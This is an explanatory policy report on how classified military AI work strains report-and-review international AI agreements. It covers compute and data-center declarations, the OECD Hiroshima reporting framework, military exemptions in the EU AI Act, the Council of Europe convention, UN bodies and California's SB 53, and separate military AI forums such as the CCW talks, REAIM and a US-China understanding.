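# Classified military AI programs and report-and-review AI agreements

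## What are report-and-review AI agreements, and why is classified work a problem for them?

In a report-and-review agreement, each party declares its own activities, and the other parties or an international body examine the declarations. Governments already use this method in human rights, climate policy and arms control. Researchers have proposed AI agreements that would rely on it at least partly, usually for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

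The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, had drawn 21 signatures by its second anniversary in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). It covers rights rather than chips or training runs. The Hiroshima framework of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, is a working example of AI reporting, but it is voluntary and the reports come from companies.

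Classified work is a problem for these agreements because reviewers start from what a state has chosen or agreed to report. Every major military power keeps part of its defense and intelligence work secret by law. A state may leave secret AI work out of its report, include it only in a total, or conceal it. Every line of the report could then be accurate even though an entire data center is missing.

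### The cycle of report and review

The agreement first sets out what each party must declare, how often, and in what detail. For example, it might require parties to declare every data center above a certain size once a year. A ministry or regulator then collects the figures, largely from companies, and submits a national report.

Reviewers then read the report. In peer review they are officials or experts from other parties; elsewhere they are permanent staff of the agreement's secretariat. They compare the report with the previous year's, other states' reports and public information, and send questions about any figures that seem inconsistent. The state answers, and corrects or adds to its report if it has made a mistake. If it refuses to answer, or its answers are not convincing, the reviewers can usually do little more than refer the matter to the governments. *Verifying International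 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of roles in nuclear affairs, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

Their own scheme for AI also starts with declarations, followed by verification and then possible enforcement. But it goes well beyond written reports, adding security features in chips, monitoring devices in data centers, interviews, and whistleblower programs. An agreement limited to reports and questions is cheaper and less intrusive, but it depends far more on how honest the report is and how much it covers.

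### What an AI declaration could contain

An AI declaration would naturally center on compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train or run models, measured in chips or operations. A state could declare each training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a compute threshold, with its developer and date. Compute is a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large training runs because, it argues, people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write workable rules that target dangerous systems directly.

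Another part would list data centers, with their locations, owners and numbers of chips. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, which leaves out small firms and private computers. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since frontier development was already approaching that scale in early 2025.

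A fuller declaration would cover the models themselves, and could include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, as well as safety measures and serious incidents. Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules that include public disclosure of all frontier models, with their training compute and test results, and limits on frontier models specialized for military purposes. Reviewers could hardly apply those limits if military models never appeared in a report.

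The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how a review body might use such material. Its technical body could require tests of models produced by declared training and give the parties a summary of the results, but not the models. The results would indicate how much capability a given amount of training compute now yields, which would help the body decide whether to revise the treaty's thresholds. Declarations would therefore help set thresholds as well as catch cheats, and missing military work would undermine both uses. If the most efficient training methods were in a classified program, the body would base its thresholds on commercial runs and set them too high.

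### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, for a way to monitor the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, from February 2025, follows the code's 11 actions.

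The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out a light version of every stage of the cycle. An organization answers all the questions at least once a year and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full and may request more information. It may remove an organization from its list for late reports, unanswered requests or inaccurate statements. The review stage is very limited. The secretariat checks that the organization comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but does not assess the substance of the answers.

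OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows the kind of report these agreements produce. OpenAI describes the risk categories it tracks and the capability levels at which it requires safeguards. Its account of testing is fairly concrete. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to provoke harmful behavior. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI answered only "yes". Anthropic, another frontier developer, answered some questions in its 2025 report by referring readers to its website.

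Participation has grown. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list held 35 reports for 2026, up from 25 for the year before. They came from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also from the French transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. More than 50 companies had pledged by May to complete the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). No defense ministry, intelligence service or Chinese organization is named on the list.

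Reports of this kind can show readers what is normal in the industry and which organizations lag behind. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 and found benefits for the companies that wrote them. But the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare, since 13 organizations described company-wide practice while 10 mixed it with accounts of particular models. Bogen and colleagues also wanted stronger verification. Version 2.0 of the framework uses tick-box questions to make comparison easier, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* shows the benefit. It studied 31 reports from June to September 2026 and found that 26 organizations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks.

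They still fall far short of what a treaty on frontier AI would need. The sections on risk, security, transparency and governance in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* cover practices, such as how a company tests its models and protects its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Those sections contain no questions about how much compute a company used or which data centers it holds. The scheme also forbids reporters to include confidential or otherwise sensitive information, so a company with a classified contract follows the rules when it leaves the contract out.

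### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it contains everything the state had to declare. Baker and colleagues use the same distinction in their AI framework. To check declared uses of compute, a verifier must establish that the models were developed as claimed and that the test results are genuine. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier must account for all the activity in known data centers and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered stock of chips.

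Review on paper can do a good deal for correctness, since every entry gives the reviewer something to test. Suppose a state declares that a developer trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the developer kept them 40 percent busy, the run used about

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A report that gives 2 × 10²⁵ for the same run leaves two-thirds of the chips' time unexplained. There may be a good explanation, such as failed runs or a lower utilization rate. Outside data can make this check more precise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how monitors might infer unauthorized training at a known data center from power consumption above the reported level.

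Completeness is much harder to test because an omitted site leaves no entry to check. Comparing reports helps somewhat. If chip-exporting states declare 200,000 chips shipped to a country that declares 160,000, reviewers have a reason to investigate, though resale, storage or worn-out chips might explain the gap. Beyond that, they need evidence from outside the reporting system, such as satellite images, sales records, intelligence or a whistleblower. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts its 12 methods partly by whether they can detect unauthorized training runs and, separately, whether they can detect unauthorized data centers.

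The gap matters because a cheat can choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to avoid detection will pick the part of the system with the lowest chance of catching it, so the chance for the system as a whole is roughly the lowest of its parts. Suppose reviewers would catch a false figure about a declared site nine times in ten and an omitted site one time in ten. Against a state that understands this, the agreement offers a one-in-ten chance, however good its arithmetic checks are. (The rule is approximate: a state could also spread small violations over several parts.)

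### Classification, and who may lift it

Classification is a legal restriction on information whose release, in a government's judgment, would harm national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels based on the expected damage: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. It gave the power to declassify information to the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor if they have classification authority, and officials the agency has formally designated. Other countries have their own rules, but the originating authority commonly keeps control of information, even after sharing it with an ally.

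The official who compiles a national AI report may lack both clearance for the military program and the authority to release figures from it, and so may the company that built the data center. An agreement that covers classified work therefore needs the cooperation of the defense or intelligence authorities before anyone writes the report.

### One state, three possible reports

Suppose an invented state, Velmora, has an agreement that covers data centers with more than 10,000 AI chips and training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Of its two commercial data centers, Northport has 100,000 chips and did two such runs during the year, and Southfield has 60,000 chips and did one. A military data center, Eastholm, has 40,000 chips and did one run on classified data.

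Northport and Southfield appear in Velmora's report in full, whatever happens to Eastholm. The treatment of classified work changes only the rest:

| Treatment | What the agreement requires | What the report contains about Eastholm | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted | Civilian work only | Nothing, or a note that defense work is outside the report | Lawful omission |
| Declared in aggregate | Civilian work in detail, defense work in ranges | "Defense: 25,000 to 50,000 chips; one to three training runs" | Lawful if the true figures fall within the ranges |
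| Hidden | All work, civilian and military | Nothing | Violation: Eastholm is an undeclared program |

Under an exemption, Velmora's report is legally complete even though it omits a fifth of its chips and a quarter of its large runs. Several existing AI laws and conventions have such exemptions. Under an aggregate declaration, reviewers learn that a military program exists and roughly how big it is, but not its test results or location. Velmora has a reason to prefer declaring a range, because it has only one military site and an exact total would reveal that site's chip count.

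If an agreement exempts defense work and requires no note about it, Velmora can lawfully leave Eastholm out of the document it submits. Under an agreement without the exemption, Velmora could submit the same document, word for word, and be in breach, because it accepted a duty to report defense work when it joined. Reviewers who have only the document cannot tell in either case whether Eastholm exists.

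Under the general law of treaties, a state may not invoke its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. If the agreement covers military data centers, classifying Eastholm as "Top Secret" therefore does not make it lawful for Velmora to leave the site out of its report. Velmora would have to negotiate an exemption or a less revealing form of declaration in advance. If a regulator instead overlooks a 12,000-chip commercial site by mistake and Velmora adds it after a reviewer's question, the first report was incomplete, but the review process has worked as intended.

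An exemption also makes it harder for reviewers to investigate work that isn't exempt. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume a breach when a state refuses. Suppose reviewers compare Velmora's report with the exporters' figures and discover that it omits the 40,000 chips. Refusing to explain the omission would count against Velmora under an agreement without exemptions, but if the agreement exempts defense, Velmora can reply that the chips serve national defense and decline to say more. It could give the same reply if the chips were in a secret commercial project, and reviewers would have no agreed way to check whether it was true.

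## Which AI laws and conventions exempt military work?

The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's new AI bodies all exclude military work, and the best-known US state law makes allowances for it. These provisions differ in scope, which affects how much of a classified program a reviewer could still see.

### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires testing, documentation and oversight of high-risk systems. Article 2(3) exempts systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

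The Act's exclusion depends on the purpose of the AI system, regardless of who builds or uses it. It covers a private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. To be exempt, a defense ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs would have to show that such recruitment is a defense purpose.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains how the Act applies to systems with both military and civilian uses. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles. They guide courts but do not create rules.) A company that sells one system to both an army and a police force must comply with the Act, because the Act does not exempt policing. The army may use that system for military purposes without complying itself. If an army adopts a product that a company sells only to civilians, the Act does not cover the army's use but still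 covers the company's civilian sales.

The difference is large where the Act bans something outright. For example, it forbids creating facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet. That ban would apply to a police force that did this to solve burglaries, but not to an intelligence service that did it solely for national security.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission favors a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* notes that the Commission also says the Act covers EU security agencies, such as the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex.

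Even a narrow reading has to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou shows how little distinguishes the two in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). In its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, the Court of Justice defined national security as the interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU law defines public security in very similar terms. The court distinguishes them by the kind of threat involved. Threats to national security are grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security deals with general and permanent risks. A company can hardly apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't yet know which threats its customers will face.

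### When a military system enters civilian use

Under recital 24, a military system comes under the Act once someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way must ensure it complies. If an army lends its drone-surveillance software to a rescue service during a flood, the rescue service must ensure the software complies.

Besliu (2026) interviewed several critics of this arrangement in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that checking a system at this stage is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data, trained the model and chose their assumptions. A purely military system will not have gone through a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's rules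 on risk management, data and cybersecurity. Its training data may also be classified or skewed toward military operations.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act covers several cases involving dual-use systems, meaning those with both military and civilian uses. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University therefore went slightly too far in saying that the Act does not explicitly address them. But the recital is not binding, and it provides no procedure for handing a system over from one use to the other.

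Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that military AI escapes all control, arguing that defense systems already have to meet "de facto mandatory" procurement, certification and operational standards. This fairly answers the charge that nobody checks military AI. The standards are less useful for a reporting agreement, because the information they require goes to the ministry that buys the system and not to civilian regulators or other states.

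The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, already supports two projects where the problem could arise. FaRADAI (€18 million) works on adaptive AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million) works on automated handling of cyber incidents. Hensoldt and Indra, which take part in them, also develop dual-use AI. Besliu reports that no single EU institution has the authority to track such systems after the projects end. Hensoldt denied that anyone had used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes, and Besliu documents no case in which a system from either project crossed over. So far the critics have shown a gap in oversight, but not the harm they predict from it.

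Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the exclusion's effect. Security agencies often depend on industry, and she argues that a supplier to both police and intelligence services would have to develop one version of its system that complies with the Act and another that does not. The second might never pay for itself. But the supplier could avoid this by selling the compliant version to everyone. It would need another version only if an agency wanted something the Act forbids or wanted to keep the documentation secret, which are the cases that matter most here.

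### A general-purpose model sold to a defense ministry

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which products such as ChatGPT run on. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model and inform the companies that build on it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties are the closest thing in EU law to an AI declaration, so it matters whether they still apply when the provider sells the same model to a defense ministry.

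The wording of the EU AI Act suggests that its rules on general-purpose AI models still apply to military work. INNOQ's *Article 2 Scope* shows that Article 2(1)(a) names AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, but the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems.

The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected to an earlier compromise text in which the military and scientific research exclusions both covered only "AI systems". In the final Act, the research exclusion covers "AI systems or AI models", but the military exclusion still covers only systems. Legislators presumably knew that they had added models to only one of the two exclusions.

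The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the model duties also continue when a provider builds the model into a system. On this reading, a developer that sells the same model to the public and to a ministry must keep documenting the model and reporting on its risks, even though the Act does not cover the ministry's intelligence or targeting system.

It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that a company trains only for a ministry. They cover models that a provider places on the EU market, and lawyers could argue over whether supplying a model under a secret defense contract counts. The government could also rely on the part of Article 2(3) that preserves national powers over security, which does not distinguish between systems and models. A ministry that trains its own model for classified use has an even stronger argument for exemption, since it sells nothing. The Act does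 not expressly settle either case.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on narrower data, opens another gap. Those who fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and the Commission's guidance uses an indicative threshold of one-third of the original training compute. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, an agency could use almost 2 × 10²⁵ to adapt the model without counting as the provider of a new one. The original developer's documentation would remain accurate for the commercial version, but the classified version might have quite different abilities.

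### National security and national defense in the Council of Europe convention

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius treats national security and national defense in separate paragraphs. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Under Article 3(4), matters of national defense "do not fall within the scope of this Convention" at all.

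A party may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but it must meet a condition if it does not. The convention excludes defense unconditionally. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) traces this exclusion to the organization's founding statute, which keeps national defense out of the organization's work, and notes that other international law still governs military AI.

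The national security exemption applies no matter who carries out the activity, but only to the extent that the activity relates to national security. The convention still covers other uses of a dual-use system, as well as ordinary police work where national security is not at stake.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That overstates the exemption as written, given its condition and the treatment of dual-use systems. The label is more accurate in practice, because each party decides for itself what its security interests are and need not announce that it is relying on the exemption. Officials can also overlook these limits. The European Commission's proposal on the convention, which EU Monitor reproduces, describes national security activities simply as "excluded from the scope".

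The convention's exemptions also limit what parties must report. Article 24 requires each party to report, within two years of joining and periodically afterward, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. It need not report on defense, or on security work to which it does not apply the convention. Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could therefore omit an unreleased model on research grounds, without citing security. Article 25 partly offsets this by requiring parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

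No state has yet had to write such a report, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September the Council of Europe, whose Secretary General keeps the formal record of signatures and ratifications, still described the EU as the "first Party".

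In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed no other ratification. Even if four states had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027. According to an update in Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The Dutch record, however, lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France.

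When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act. The Act's military exclusion will therefore shape how the EU carries out the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* warned, when both texts were still drafts, that if both left out defense and national security, neither would set binding standards for those areas.

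### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Its preamble restricts the work of both to "the non-military domain". Governments discuss military AI in separate talks.

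Neither body collects national declarations. The panel summarizes existing research in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Participants in the dialogue exchange experience. The restriction would matter more if governments later wanted to base a reporting scheme on these bodies. The panel already has the scientific expertise to judge what a given amount of compute can produce, but it could not ask about military compute until the General Assembly changed its terms of reference. The Assembly may reconsider them at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

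For now, the panel can assess the risk that commercial models help criminals carry out cyberattacks but, on a plain reading of the resolution, not how armies use the same models for cyberattacks. The resolution does not mention intelligence work or national security, so it is unclear whether the panel can assess how a civilian intelligence agency uses them.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information. It has no general military exclusion, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

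SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish in order to protect US national security, among other interests. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the security concern permits, and must keep the full text for five years.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are not made public. They matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before release, and rules that begin at release would miss that period. But the summaries cover the company's own use, not a government customer's, and a state emergency office has no automatic right to federal classified information.

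The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about redaction. It would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and, on request, to show state officials a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Officials could therefore have seen trade secrets but not classified material. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law.

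China has no single statute comparable to the EU's. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A purely military model is therefore outside their scope, even without a military exemption. The Data Security Law separately leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

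### The governments' reasons and the critics' replies

European governments justify the exemption first by the division of powers between the EU and its member states. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites that rule. The recital also describes public international law as a better framework for lethal force than a regulation on AI products, and cites the operational needs of security agencies. California had less choice about exempting military work, since a US state generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

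Vogiatzoglou answers that the member states claim more than their powers allow. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice confined the national security exception to what governments do by themselves. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law still applies. An exclusion that also covers contractors arguably conflicts with that case law, which ranks above the Act. On the same reasoning, data protection law still applies to an agency's AI system if the system uses personal data that a private company first collected.

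She finds the Council of Europe's national security exemption particularly hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. According to the explanatory report, human rights treaties still bind states in areas the AI convention leaves out. Those treaties protect a person who can bring a case against unlawful surveillance, but they give reviewers no information about how many chips a ministry has or what its models can do.

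Other critics worry about enforcement. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, quoted in SecurityWeek, said the convention's principles were so broad and "fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty. Civil society groups also fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover border control or the policing of protest, which is easier because member states have no shared definition of the term. Vogiatzoglou cites the bad precedent of the Pegasus affair, in which European governments invoked national security over their use of spyware.

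These arguments are strongest for surveillance and policing, where a narrower exemption would bring many systems back under the rules. They are weaker for frontier AI, because a large training run at a military data center, for a model only the armed forces will use, is a defense activity even under the strictest definition.

### One commercial model under each type of exemption

The clauses fall into four types:

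| Type of exemption | Examples | What decides whether work is exempt | What remains open to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose | EU AI Act, Article 2(3); Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | What someone uses the system for | Other uses of the same system |
| By actor | SB 53 on lawful federal activity | Who carries out the activity | The developer's own conduct |
| By subject | Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4); UN resolution 79/325 | The field to which the matter belongs | Civilian matters |
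| By right to redact | SB 53 on published documents | Whether publication would harm national security | The rest of the document and, usually, the reason for the gap |

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it to the public in Europe and the United States. The company then fine-tunes a copy on intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, which runs the copy on a classified network.

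Under the EU's purpose test, a European agency's version is exempt while the agency uses it only for national security. The company must still document the original model and notify the Commission of it. If the agency passes its version to the police for fraud inquiries, that use falls under the Act. The police would then need technical documents that the agency might refuse to declassify.

Under the subject test, if the agency belongs to the armed forces, its system is a matter of national defense and the Council of Europe convention does not cover it. If the agency is civilian, the national security paragraph applies instead, so its government could choose to apply the convention and report on the system. In either case, the UN panel could discuss published research on the commercial model, but not a military agency's adaptation of it.

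Under California's law, the company can leave the agency's lawful operations out of its assessment of catastrophic risk only if the agency is part of the US federal government, so an allied country's agency would not qualify. The law still covers the company's own work. If the fine-tuned copy counts as a substantially modified version, the company would ordinarily have to publish a report when it delivers the copy. A federal agency could remove that duty by including in the contract a secrecy term that strictly conflicts with publication.

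Without such a term, the company would publish the report and black out the passages that could harm national security. Readers would then know that the company had withheld something, and usually why, which none of the other exemptions guarantees. The company would also have to keep the full text for five years, which would give an official with the right clearance time to compare the two versions.

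## Do the separate talks on military AI require reporting?

Governments that leave military AI out of civilian agreements can argue that other forums deal with it. This division makes some sense because the diplomats who negotiate on weapons in Geneva know international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) better than product regulators do.

If military AI is left to separate forums, a report-and-review agreement needs those forums to collect the information that the civilian ones don't. So far, no military forum requires a state to declare a model, a training run or a data center.

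| Forum | What it covers | Who takes part | Is it binding? | Required declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | The 128 parties to the parent convention | Undecided; the experts have two years to draft an instrument | None so far |
| General Assembly resolutions and 2026 exchanges | Military AI, mainly outside autonomous weapons | Open to all UN members; the United States stayed away in 2026 | No | None; states may submit views |
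| REAIM summits | Responsible military use of AI | 80 states in 2026, of which 35 signed the outcome | No | None |
| Political Declaration | Military AI in general | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | No | None with set contents |
| Shenzhen understanding | Human involvement in military decisions | The United States and China | No published text | None published |

### Autonomous weapons

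The oldest of these talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Support has grown for a two-tier instrument, which would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use in line with humanitarian law, and restrict the rest.

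Much of the argument is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only weapons that perform all three functions, partly to exclude guided missiles. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most states would drop it, because the definition might otherwise not cover a weapon that only injures people or damages property. These disputes reflect the states' own interests in which weapons a future instrument would leave out. But even the widest of these definitions covers only weapons, so a general-purpose model that analysts use to summarize intercepted messages falls outside all of them, however capable it is.

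The group's mandate ran until the end of 2026. At a review conference that November, the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains. In October, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an instrument, but that majority cannot override one party's objection in Geneva.

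A future instrument could require reporting. The convention's amended protocol on mines already requires its parties to report every year on matters such as mine clearance, national legislation and what they have told their troops about the rules. Reports under a similar protocol on autonomous weapons might show other states how an army tests and reviews such weapons, though there would be little reason for them to cover chips or training runs.

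Review can also fail under a binding treaty. At the November conference, procedural disputes prevented the parties from reviewing how they had implemented the existing convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

### The General Assembly's resolutions and exchanges

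The General Assembly's work on AI in the military domain covers a broader subject, including intelligence analysis, logistics and advice to commanders. In December 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states for a similar report on autonomous weapons. The Assembly asked for opinions about opportunities and risks, so a state could answer fully without describing its own programs. The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 listed 11 priorities for further talks, including transparency and confidence-building measures.

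The Assembly adopted its next resolution, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution provided for a three-day meeting where states could "further share perspectives" on the report, followed by a written factual summary. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. Most of the discussion concerned AI in combat, such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative opposed any binding measure.

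The United States supported the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also voted against the successor. In November 2026, another Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that leaves out military uses, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН*. Russia has therefore sponsored a resolution limited to civilian AI while resisting binding rules in the forums that are supposed to cover military AI. A government that does both can say in each forum that military AI should be handled in the other, which leaves it without rules in either.

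### REAIM and the Political Declaration

Smaller groups of states have tried to agree on principles outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, in 2023. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a list of non-binding recommendations, including that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Only 35 of the 80 states signed, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China did not sign. Support has fallen since the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, where around 60 states endorsed the text.

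The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to a promise to report. Endorsing states say they will make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the Declaration's measures, which include testing, legal review and oversight by senior officials. But each state decides what is appropriate, and the Declaration sets no format or deadline and names no reviewer.

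The Declaration also calls on states to ensure that their own defense personnel can understand and audit the methods, data sources and documentation used to develop military AI. This is a sensible internal control for a classified program, but it gives other states nothing to review.

### The Shenzhen understanding

CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to the channel in September. The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The most detailed US account of what they agreed about military AI comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the commitment: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major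 military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The second, much narrower version would allow drones to choose their own targets within an operation that a general had approved. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

China's account is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That passage does not mention military decisions or an agreement.

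No written statement released after the talks contained the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work. Neither has published any means of checking it. Checking would be difficult even with a detailed text, because to an outside observer, a strike that an officer approved in two seconds on a machine's recommendation looks the same as one that nobody approved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

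Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement in Lima in November 2024. Both governments published written accounts in which they recorded that the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each could hold the other to that commitment. The statement covered only that decision, though, and it provided for no declarations or inspections either.

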